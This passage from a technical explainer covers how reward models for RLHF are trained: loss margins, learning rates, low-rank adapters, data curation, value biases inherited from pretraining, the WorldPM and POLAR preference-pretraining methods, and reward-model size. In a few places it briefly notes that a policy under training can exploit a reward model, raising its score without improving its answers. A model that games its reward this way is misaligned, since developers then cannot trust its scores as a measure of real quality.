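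Ahrabian and colleagues therefore measured the overlap between a benchmark's top models and the best starting checkpoints. If two of a benchmark's five best models are also among the five best starting checkpoints, the overlap is 0.4. A regression that combined two coding benchmarks, one safety benchmark, one instruction-following benchmark and the parameter count improved the overlap by 18% on average for the top five to ten models. They fitted the final version of the regression to all 40 models, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. Benchmarks can narrow the list to a handful of candidates, which the developer can then test by training a reward model from each on a sample of the preference data.

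### Replacing the output layer and setting the loss

Fine-tuning a scalar reward model starts with replacing the output layer with a linear head that outputs a single score. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, this replaces about 131 million weights with 4,096. The new weights usually start out random, so the first scores are meaningless.

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals can conflict. A single model would have to learn both to choose the more helpful answer and to recognise prompts that call for a refusal. The training data combined 1.4 million of Meta's own comparisons with 1.5 million public ones. Both models trained on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The safety model's mix included 10% helpfulness data, which made it more accurate on pairs where both answers were safe.

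Meta's annotators also recorded how much better the preferred answer was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure". The loss uses this as a margin m, which is large for clear preferences and small for close ones:

loss = −ln σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

A pair whose scores differ by 0.8 has a loss of 0.37 without a margin. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.80, and the scores have to differ by 1.8 for the loss to fall back to 0.37. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when people saw a clear difference.

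The margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, mainly on pairs with a clear difference. On Meta's own helpfulness test pairs, the model agreed with annotators 81% of the time when they rated one answer significantly better. Agreement fell to 55%, little better than chance, when they rated the difference negligible. *Llama 2* argues that accuracy on the clear cases matters most for improving the policy.

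### Epochs, learning rate and batch size

Reward models have traditionally trained for only one epoch, or one pass through the training data, because a large network can soon memorise a modest set of pairs. Meta found that longer training could lead to overfitting. The one-epoch limit now looks too strict. Eight of the eighteen best reward models trained for *RewardBench 2* had two epochs of training, and extra epochs did not by themselves harm the policies trained against such models. Instead of fixing the number in advance, developers can save checkpoints and keep the one that does best on pairs held back from training. Ahrabian and colleagues did this every 20 steps.

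Reward models need a low learning rate, because large updates to the weights can destroy what the network learned in pretraining. Meta used a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for its 70-billion-parameter reward model and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for smaller ones, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT. Both reward-model rates rose over the first 3% of steps and then decayed to a tenth of their peak. Ahrabian and colleagues searched for the best rate separately for each model, between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. Comparing checkpoints requires such a search, because using a single rate for all of them could make a good checkpoint look bad.

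Batch size mostly affects how much compute training takes. Liu and colleagues at Skywork used 256 pairs per step in early experiments and 10,240 in their final runs. One pass over 26 million pairs takes about 100,000 steps at the smaller size and 2,500 at the larger. The larger batches, together with a constant learning rate, saved about 35% of the training compute without changing the final accuracy.

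### Full training or low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and the optimiser needs extra memory for each weight it updates. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to some of the network's matrices:

W′ = W + BA

W is the original matrix. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. A 4,096 by 4,096 W has 16.8 million weights. At rank 4, B and A together have 32,768, about 0.2% as many. After training, the developer adds BA to W once, so the finished reward model takes no more compute to run than one whose weights were all trained.

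Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two methods at Google on three sizes of PaLM 2, a 2023 language model. They put adapters on the attention matrices, which control how each token draws on the others, leaving less than 0.1% of the larger model's weights to train. The table gives the percentage of held-out examples that each reward model judged correctly. The adapters have rank 8 for harmlessness and rank 4 for the other tasks.

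| PaLM 2 size | Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | Phone control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (largest) | Full | 76.6 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| S (largest) | Adapters | 79.1 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 91.2 |
| XS | Full | 77.0 | 82.0 | 78.1 | 88.6 |
| XS | Adapters | 76.8 | 81.8 | 76.8 | 89.7 |
| XXS (smallest) | Full | 73.4 | 80.2 | 75.4 | 84.4 |
| XXS (smallest) | Adapters | 72.5 | 77.8 | 73.2 | 85.8 |

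Averaged over the four tasks, adapters come within 0.2 points of full training at the two larger sizes and fall 1 point short at the smallest. Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that adapters work better on larger models. The trend is plausible but weak. When only the adapter rank changed on the largest model, harmlessness accuracy ranged from 75.0% to 79.1% with no clear relation to rank, so differences of a point or two may be noise. It is safer to conclude that a rank as low as 4 is usually enough.

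Training the reward models with adapters used 43% to 74% of the peak memory of full training and ran 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. Adapters often need a higher learning rate. For harmlessness and summaries, the best rates were 1 × 10⁻⁵ for full training and 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for adapters. For helpfulness, however, the best rate for rank-16 adapters was lower than for full training of the same model, so a developer who switches methods should search for the best learning rate again.

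All of these accuracies were measured on test examples similar to the training data, not on answers from a policy under training. Sidahmed and colleagues warn that adapters may be prone to overfitting and to exploitation by the policy. Their reinforcement learning experiments don't settle this, because they used one fixed reward model per dataset and compared adapters with full training only for the policy and its value model.

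### Refreshing the data as the policy changes

*Llama 2* warns that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy once the policy's answers drift from the training data. So before each new round of tuning, Meta's annotators compared answers from the latest chat models, working in weekly batches. The two answers to a prompt came from different model variants and were sampled at different temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. This process produced five successive versions of the policy. Meta also kept public comparisons of other models' answers in the training data, since they did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit.

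When a new batch arrives, the developer can continue training the earlier reward model, or return to the language model and train on old and new pairs together. Continuing takes less compute because the earlier model already ranks most pairs correctly. But the model keeps any errors it learned from the earlier data, and training only on new pairs may make it forget some of what it learned from the old ones. Meta saw this kind of forgetting in the third version of its policy, which learned only from the second version's answers and got worse at writing rhyming lines. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions corrected this. The more cautious choice for a reward model is to train on the full collection, as Liu and colleagues did at Skywork in every round.

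They also collected new labels where the reward model was weak. The method runs the current reward model on human-labelled pairs and records p, the probability it gives to the human choice. If the model is wrong (p is 0.5 or less), the method takes the eight most similar pairs from an unlabelled pool and sends them for labelling. If the model is right, the method takes 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up. For example, it takes four new pairs when p is 0.6 and one when p is 0.95.

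### How far better data can replace size

Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and spent most of their effort deciding which labels to trust. In the first stage, human annotators checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol that required them to look up factual claims with a search engine and have code run before judging it. Language models then labelled further pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

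The second stage used no new human labels. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair stayed in the training set. If not, language models decided. A separate reward model, trained only on human-checked data, filtered the pairs further. The two stages kept 26 million pairs.

Curating the data mattered more than adding more of it. In tests on an early version of the dataset, a model trained with 12 million additional uncurated pairs was no better than one trained on the small initial set alone. Accuracy kept rising as curated pairs were added, and about 290,000 of them were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

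The human checking also had to be thorough. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding notes on the requirements for a good answer to each prompt raised it to 72.1, and the full protocol with search and other tools raised it to 74.2. In a related test, filtering by language models alone, without human examples, added 0.1 points.

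The next table compares five of the finished models with that 70-billion-parameter model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. The last two columns, Factuality and Ties, are parts of *RewardBench 2*. Factuality measures how well a model identifies the answer without factual errors. Ties uses questions with several correct answers and tests whether every correct answer scores clearly above every wrong one.

| Reward model | Average over seven benchmarks | Factuality | Ties |
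|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9 | 58.2 | 34.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-1.7B | 75.2 | 65.8 | 48.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-4B | 77.8 | 77.3 | 67.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 79.3 | 79.8 | 72.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| Earlier 70B model | 73.8 | 74.1 | 86.2 |

The model with 1.7 billion parameters has a higher average than one about 40 times its size. Liu and colleagues describe this as bridging the gap in model size, but the small model is still 8 points worse on factuality and 37 points worse on ties. During policy training, a reward model that misses factual errors will reward some of them, which was Meta's original worry. One whose scores differ more among correct answers than between correct and wrong ones will push the policy towards a favoured style as much as towards the truth.

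The data also differ between the models, so the table doesn't show that size no longer matters. Among the Qwen3 models, all trained on the same pairs, every increase in size raised the average. Liu and colleagues left out larger starting models because of cost, but say they would do better still. Curated data can make a small reward model competitive with a large one trained on worse data, but the best evidence here still suggests that the larger model is better when both are trained on the good data.

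### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model inherits value biases as well as knowledge from its starting checkpoint. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied 10 leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Six started from Llama 3 models and four from Gemma 2 models.

Their method, exhaustive token search, uses the reward model to score each token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Sorting the scores shows which answers the reward model would push a policy towards or away from, without any sampling. An earlier study used this method to compare two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

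Christian and colleagues measured such differences with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency (individual goals) and includes words such as "success" and "skills". Another covers communion (relationships) and includes "love" and "friends". For the main comparison, they scored only the listed words, not the whole vocabulary, on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

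Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for a question about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just how common a word is. The effect was medium-sized (standardised difference of 0.40 to 0.43). In a search over every token that both families share, the ten highest-scoring answers from Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Llama-based models therefore favoured agency words only relative to Gemma-based models, since their own top answers still included more communion words.

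A second set of word lists, for five moral concerns, gave weaker results. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity lower. On questions about the worst thing, this difference clearly reversed only for care. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both kinds of question, which is hard to interpret as a value judgement.

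The difference exists before any reward model training. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the original language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to the same words. It appeared in both the pretrained and chat versions.

They then compared whole vocabularies by treating the difference between two language models as an implicit reward, much as DPO does. The plain log ratio of probabilities gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore multiplied it by the token's average probability:

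score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p and q are the probabilities under the two models. If a token has a probability of 2% under one and 30% under the other, the score is 0.16 × 2.71, or 0.43. A junk token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹ has a larger log ratio, 6.9, but a score of almost zero. Christian and colleagues computed the score for all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 chat models with three Gemma 2 chat models. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in the Llama direction in every pairing, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

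### How much preference data it takes to change them

To see whether fine-tuning removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They kept the preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss and all other settings the same for both. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and searched the full vocabulary at each checkpoint.

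The gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first few checkpoints. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words such as "families". The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training, but the gap remained.

More data helped, and its source made little difference. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models that started from Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and their gap from the other two families did not close even with the most data. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap. Their training included a term that preserves the network's ability to generate text, which may have preserved the bias as well.

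The 100,000 figure is specific to this setup. Christian and colleagues trained adapters with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, while Sidahmed and colleagues got their best results on two tasks with rates 10 to 20 times higher. Rates don't transfer exactly between models, but training adapters at such a low rate may leave more of the starting checkpoint intact than full fine-tuning would. The early plateau is some evidence that the runs didn't stop too soon. The ten public models did not include Skywork-Reward-V2, so it is unclear whether its 26 million curated pairs would remove the difference.

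The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers. Earlier work that searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens found similar patterns, but a paragraph of advice contains much more for a reward model to score than a single noun does. The controlled training covered only models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, although public reward models with up to 27 billion show the same difference. Christian and colleagues did not train a policy against these reward models, so the size of the effect on a finished chat model is unknown.

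If the effect does carry over, it complicates the case for sharing a checkpoint with the policy, because the bias would enter training twice, through the reference model in the KL penalty and through the reward model's scores. But starting the reward model from another family would replace one set of inherited values with another, and would risk the poor PPO results that come with mixed lineages. Developers can look for such differences before choosing a checkpoint by comparing language models on a question with a one-word answer. This takes a single pass through each model, because that pass gives the probability of every possible next token.

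## Adding a pretraining stage before the preference data

A reward model gets nearly all of its training before it sees any preference pairs. The language model behind the larger POLAR reward model, described below, was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. A set of 100,000 preference pairs, at about 2,000 tokens a pair, adds 200 million tokens, or one for every 20,000 tokens of pretraining. Language pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, so a reward model has to learn most of what it knows about comparing answers from the preference pairs.

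Preference pretraining adds a large training stage between language-model pretraining and fine-tuning on the preference data, using comparisons that don't require paid annotators. The loss is usually some version of the Bradley-Terry loss, so the main design choice is where the comparisons come from.

### Comparisons from forums and edits

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced the stage in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They had found that training on comparisons worked much better than imitating the preferred text when quality was a matter of degree, as it is with summaries. The two methods did about equally well on right-or-wrong tasks, such as judging whether code passes its tests. Good comparisons from people were expensive, so they built pretraining comparisons from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected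 vandalism. Each of these datasets typically held millions of pairs, while the fine-tuning that followed used thousands to tens of thousands.

Askell and colleagues also changed the form of the pairs. If text A was better than text B, the reward model learned to score A higher with the label "good" than with "bad", and B higher with "bad" than with "good". This doubles the number of pairs and teaches the model whether a text is good, but not how it ranks against other texts. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, reward models pretrained this way were on average 5 points more accurate than ones pretrained on the original rankings. After 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2 points. They suspect that a ranking learned from a forum often conflicts with the one needed later, so fine-tuning first has to undo it. An experiment with synthetic data supported this.

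The tests covered summaries, common-sense inference and five ethics datasets, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, preference pretraining clearly raised accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still improved, but by less. They improved even on tasks that had little in common with the forum data, which suggests that they had learned something general about judging text.

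The accuracies come from held-out examples of the same datasets as the fine-tuning pairs, so they measure how quickly a reward model learns a new task. It took a larger experiment to test whether the model also handles unfamiliar answers better.

### WorldPM and 15 million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team scaled the idea up in *WorldPM*. They paired answers to the same forum question and counted the one with more net votes as better. To choose a forum, they compared three, training a separate Qwen2.5-7B model on 800,000 pairs from each. The Stack Exchange model scored 84.4% on RewardBench, the Reddit model 77.0% and the Quora model 69.0%. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 83.3%, although most of RewardBench does not involve mathematics.

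They then collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, or 30 billion tokens, and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one epoch. The effect of more data depended on the kind of test.

| Kind of test | What the reward model has to do | Effect of more preference pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spot planted factual errors, or polished answers that miss the question | Loss fell steadily at every size |
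| Objective | Pick the correct answer in code, maths, knowledge and instruction following | No improvement at 1.5B, little at 7B, steady improvement on all tests at 72B |
| Subjective | Match the preferences of people or of GPT-4 | Loss levelled off quickly or rose at every size |

On some of the harder objective tests, such as graduate-level science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse with more data. Forum votes therefore seem to contain information about correctness that only a large model can extract. Askell and colleagues also found a size threshold, though a much lower one.

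Wang and colleagues attribute the subjective results partly to style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of validation pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% where the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed level while the second rose slowly, so the model was relying less on length. Some of the subjective tests favor longer answers, so a model that relies less on length scores lower on them. When Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests. Even with this correction, more training data didn't lower the loss, which they leave unexplained.

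Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without the forum stage on three public datasets of curated pairs. The table gives the models' average accuracies over the eight objective tests, to show how much of the benefit remains after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B without | 7B with | 72B without | 72B with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 67.3 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
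| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 68.1 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 72.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 |

At 72 billion parameters, the gain from pretraining on forum votes shrinks from 5.2 points with 7,000 curated pairs to 0.8 with 800,000. The largest curated set without forum data also scores higher than either smaller set with it, so on these tests, several hundred thousand more curated pairs helped more than 15 million forum votes. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so the table doesn't show how many forum votes equal one curated pair.

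Wang and colleagues also trained a policy, QwQ-32B, with GRPO against two 72-billion-parameter reward models that were identical except that only one had gone through the forum stage. The policy trained with the forum-pretrained model scored higher on all eight evaluations. Its gains on the team's five private tests ranged from 1.1 points on open questions to 7.9 on code, and the score on Arena Hard, a public test of difficult user requests, rose from 91.1 to 93.1. These results are better evidence for the forum stage than the reward models' accuracies, though nobody outside Alibaba can check the private tests.

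Wang and colleagues note that developers can now check code and mathematics with rules, and factual claims by searching for sources. The objective tests, which improved most with scale, therefore cover the areas where developers depend least on a reward model. They depend on one most for subjective quality, where the evidence that scale helps is mixed. More forum data did not lower the loss on the subjective tests. But when the 72-billion-parameter model, before any fine-tuning, picked the best of a policy's answers, its picks kept improving on Arena Hard up to about 10 million pairs of forum data. Wang and colleagues expect better annotation to do more for subjective quality than a larger pretraining set.

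### Learning to recognise the same author

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, which pretrains a reward model without votes or other judgements of quality. The reward model learns to predict whether two answers came from the same language model. Whoever generates the answers knows which model wrote each, so nobody has to label them.

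Dou and colleagues motivate POLAR with the formula behind DPO, in which any reward corresponds to some target policy. They infer that a reward model could measure how close the policy's answers are to the target's. This is more an analogy than a derivation, because the formula uses exact probabilities, while POLAR has to estimate closeness from one answer from each.

For each training example, one language model writes two answers to a prompt p, called A₁ and A₂, and another model writes a third, B. The loss is

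loss = −ln σ( r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B) )

The reward model reads the prompt and two answers together and outputs one score. If it gives −2 to a pair by the same author and −3 to a mixed pair, the difference is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Training raises the scores of same-author pairs and lowers those of mixed pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but it compares two pairs of answers and doesn't use any labels for which answers are good.

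Most prompts were fragments of ordinary text, 1 to 1,024 tokens long, which the models continued. The models were 53 pretrained models, 53 chat models and 78 intermediate checkpoints of one further model. Together they supplied 3.6 trillion tokens, about 1% of them from the chat models. Dou and colleagues trained a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model on 0.94 trillion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter one on all 3.6 trillion. Both started from InternLM2.5 language models.

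The second stage trains the model to judge quality, using human rankings of three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer replaces A₁, the second-best replaces A₂ and the worst replaces B, with the same loss as before. After pretraining alone, the 1.8-billion-parameter model picked the answer people preferred 66.3% of the time, about the same as a commercial text-similarity model. Fine-tuning on the rankings raised this to 74.0%.

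### The role of the reference answer

When POLAR trains a policy, a reference answer replaces A₁ and the policy's answer replaces A₂. The score measures how well the policy's answer matches the reference, so POLAR is closer to a grader here than to an ordinary reward model. Dou and colleagues used GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, rather than human annotators, to write references for 1.25 million prompts.

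In one of their examples, the question is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference answer is that there are three. An exact copy of the reference scores 0.69, and a correct sentence in different words scores −1.3. An answer that spells out the word, counts correctly and concludes "3" scores −6.5, while wrong answers score between about −9.5 and −10.9. The correct answers all score above the wrong ones, but the score of the answer with visible counting is closer to those of most wrong answers than to that of the exact copy. A policy trained on these scores would learn to be as brief as the reference, as well as correct.

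On open-ended requests, a good answer may score only slightly higher than a bad one. When the prompt asked for a witty one-line summary of the novel *Dune*, a good summary in a fresh style scored −6.9, while a near-copy of the reference that replaced the giant sandworms with dark wizards scored −7.7. One reference can represent only one good answer, and Dou and colleagues suggest using several per prompt for such tasks.

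### A scaling law for the pretraining loss

Dou and colleagues fitted the loss on held-out pretraining data as a function of the number of parameters, N:

L = 0.9 × N^−0.0425

Doubling the parameter count N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.0425, or 0.971, which cuts it by about 3%. Using ten times as many parameters cuts it by 9%. Halving the loss would take about 12 million times as many parameters, if the law held that far. A similar law for training compute has an exponent of −0.0342, so doubling the compute cuts the loss by 2.3%.

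The fits are close, with R² of about 0.99, but they come from five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and at most 54 billion training tokens. Both finished reward models lie outside that range, the larger by a factor of seven in parameters and more than sixty in data. The loss also measures how well a model recognises authors. The law can help a developer plan a pretraining run, but it doesn't predict how much a policy will improve.

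### Policy training with POLAR

The more direct evidence comes from PPO runs on four policies. Each score in the table is an average over 20 benchmarks. The WorldPM column gives results for the 72-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback.

| Policy | Before PPO | WorldPM, 72B | POLAR, 1.8B | POLAR, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
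| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

The smaller POLAR model improved a policy about 18 times its size by 4 points, a bigger gain than a reward model 40 times larger than this POLAR model achieved. This appears to be strong evidence that a reward model can be much smaller than the policy it trains, but POLAR had a reference answer from a leading model for every prompt, and WorldPM had none. Dou and colleagues also tried adding references to the competing reward models' prompts, but those models did worse with them, probably because they had never trained with any.

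Increasing POLAR's size from 1.8 to 7 billion parameters added 3.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.9 for Qwen2.5-32B and about 0.6 for each of the other two policies. About 30% of the Llama gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 50 to 72. Wang and colleagues found that AlpacaEval scores closely follow answer length unless the scorer corrects for it. The larger POLAR model had also trained on almost four times as many tokens, so none of these gains isolates the effect of size.

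### Separating pretraining from references

Dou and colleagues used an ablation with InternLM3-8B as the policy to measure how much POLAR pretraining and the references each contributed. They trained one set of reward models on the 150,000 ranked prompts with references but no POLAR pretraining. They trained a second set, of ordinary scalar reward models, on the same rankings with neither.

| Reward model | Policy average, 1.8B | Policy average, 7B |
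|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Scalar, no pretraining or references | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| References, no pretraining | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| References and pretraining | 62.60 | 63.18 |

At 1.8 billion parameters, references added 1.9 points and pretraining added a further 3.2. At 7 billion, references added 1.0 and pretraining a further 2.4. Pretraining contributed more at both sizes, and the small pretrained model beat the large one without pretraining. The gain from pretraining didn't grow with model size, as it had in the earlier work on forum data, but that may be chance because the comparison covers only two sizes and one policy.

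This barely showed in preference accuracy. At 7 billion parameters, the model without pretraining predicted human choices 76.5% of the time and the pretrained one 76.3%. The mismatch matters for testing any reward model, because a developer who relied on accuracy alone would have dropped the pretraining stage.

The ablation doesn't rule out the possibility that POLAR mostly passes on the abilities of GPT-4o and the other models that wrote the references. To test this, Dou and colleagues fine-tuned three of the policies directly on the same references. This left InternLM3-8B at 56.44 and Qwen2.5-7B at 54.66, both slightly below where they started, and raised Qwen2.5-32B by 1.3 points. PPO with the larger POLAR model raised each of the three by roughly 6 to 7 points, so the references alone don't explain the gains. The policy experiments didn't include a fair comparison with another supervisor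 that can use references, such as a language model prompted to compare the policy's answer with the reference.

### Doubts about recognising authors

A reward model can recognise which model wrote an answer without understanding the answer. For example, some of the models in POLAR's pool tended to repeat themselves. Dou and colleagues shortened the repeated passages but kept traces of the repetition because it helps to identify the model. Length, formatting and frequently used phrases are similar clues.

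Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They trained a reward model for images and text, using human captions as the good examples and the policy's captions for the same images as the bad ones. It was right on 36% of benchmark pairs, well below chance, and in best-of-n it picked captions that described more objects missing from the image. The two sets of captions differed in author, length and style as well as accuracy, and the reward model learned all of those differences. POLAR's human rankings and references give it some protection that this model lacked, but its first stage could still teach it the same shortcut.

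A related risk is that the reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) also trains a model to distinguish the policy's answers from good examples and uses its output as the reward. If that model has learned only from the initial policy's answers, it can keep rewarding features that no longer separate the policy's answers from the examples. The paper's remedy is to retrain the model on recent answers throughout the run. POLAR stays fixed during PPO. It learned from the outputs of 184 policies instead of one, which should make it harder to exploit, but none of those policies had been trained against POLAR.

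The results above also come from the team that built POLAR, so independent replication would be valuable. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses a POLAR score as one of several rewards for models that write peer reviews and replies to them. The score rose steadily over 800 training steps, which shows that a policy can learn from POLAR on a new task. But optimisation can raise a reward without improving the answers, so the rise doesn't confirm the original gains.

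### Cheaper comparisons in 2026

More recently, researchers have looked for comparisons that are quick to make and harder to solve by shortcuts. Li and colleagues take a caption from the web and change one fact, so that "a red fence" becomes "a blue fence", and train the reward model to prefer the original. The author and style stay the same, and the length mostly does too. Building 22,000 such pairs takes 10 seconds on one processor core.

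Li and colleagues freeze the language model and train only a linear head, which reads an intermediate layer instead of the last one. The choice of layer made a difference of 5.8 points on a 4-billion-parameter model. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for models that handle images and text, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. Training took about a thousandth of the compute of full fine-tuning. They also describe a text-only predecessor by an overlapping team, which treats the true continuation of a web page as the better answer and continuations from other pages as the worse ones.

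The choice of wrong answer matters a great deal. When the worse caption came from another image, the reward model was right on 99% of its training pairs but did worse on the benchmark than a model with no such training. Any scheme whose wrong answers are easy to spot may have the same problem.

When even the better head chose the best of 16 captions from a policy, the chosen captions contained about as many invented objects as captions written without selection. Li and colleagues then retrained the head on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own outputs, which automatic checks had marked as right or wrong. The share of captions with invented objects fell by 5.1 points, although the head's benchmark score dropped. A few thousand comparisons from the policy itself reduced invented objects more than tens of thousands of generic ones had. However, the study used the same object check to label the captions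 and measure the result, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of error.

*WildReward* (2026) takes labels from users' next messages in real conversations, so a reply like "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" counts in favour of the answer before it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains models to score individual reasoning steps without using step labels or correct final answers, and reports results competitive with those of models trained on expert labels.

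### When the stage is worth its cost

Pretraining the larger POLAR model took 175 hours on 912 NVIDIA H800 data-centre GPUs, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. The smaller one took about 18,000. Fine-tuning the larger model took 8 GPU-hours, and a PPO run on a policy with 7 or 8 billion parameters took about 1,500. The larger pretraining run therefore used as many GPU-hours as about a hundred such PPO runs, not counting the compute other models used to write its trillions of training tokens. Dou and colleagues expect this data to cost considerably more to prepare than ordinary pretraining text. Forum votes are far cheaper because people have already written and judged the answers.

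A POLAR-sized run is hard to justify for a developer who trains one policy, but it may be justified for a laboratory that will reuse the reward model across many policies and tasks, particularly if good reference answers are easy to get. Most developers can avoid the expense by starting from a reward model that someone else has pretrained, such as the WorldPM model released by Qwen. Fine-tuning one costs little more than fine-tuning an ordinary checkpoint of the same size, but developers can choose only from the available sizes and model families. The poor PPO results with mixed lineages are also a reason to test the reward model on a short policy run first.

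The stage is most useful with a few thousand curated pairs and a large reward model. With several hundred thousand good pairs, WorldPM's advantage at 72 billion parameters shrank to under a point, and the money would probably be better spent on improving the labels. Skywork's curated pairs, for example, produced strong reward models without a separate stage of pretraining on forum data. POLAR's gain persisted with 150,000 ranked prompts, but the method needs a reference answer for every training prompt. When no available model or person can write a good reference, for example because the policy is already better than all of them, POLAR has no suitable answer to compare the policy's answers with.

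## Choosing the size of a reward model trained on preferences

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a policy with 175 billion parameters, against a reward model with only 6 billion. The InstructGPT paper explains that the small reward model saved a lot of compute, and that training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a starting point for the value model. Neither reason is evidence that the small reward model judged answers as well as a large one would have.

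Other developers have chosen very different ratios. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) gave each policy a reward model of the same size. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee et al., 2025) trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies against a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Smaller research projects often match the two sizes, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) did, or use a good public reward model. For example, *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu et al., 2026) used the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 for most of its runs.

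| Project | Policy | Reward model | Reward model's starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 175B | 6B | GPT-3, 6B |
| Bai and colleagues (2022) | Up to 52B | Same as the policy | Anthropic's language model, after preference pretraining |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 70B | 70B | Llama 2 chat model |
| WorldPM's policy experiment (2025) | 32B | 72B | Qwen2.5-72B, with and without the forum stage |
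| Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) | 8B and 14B | 72B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) | 1B to 3B | Same as the policy | Same model families as the policy |
| Yin and colleagues (2026) | 3B to 8B | 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |

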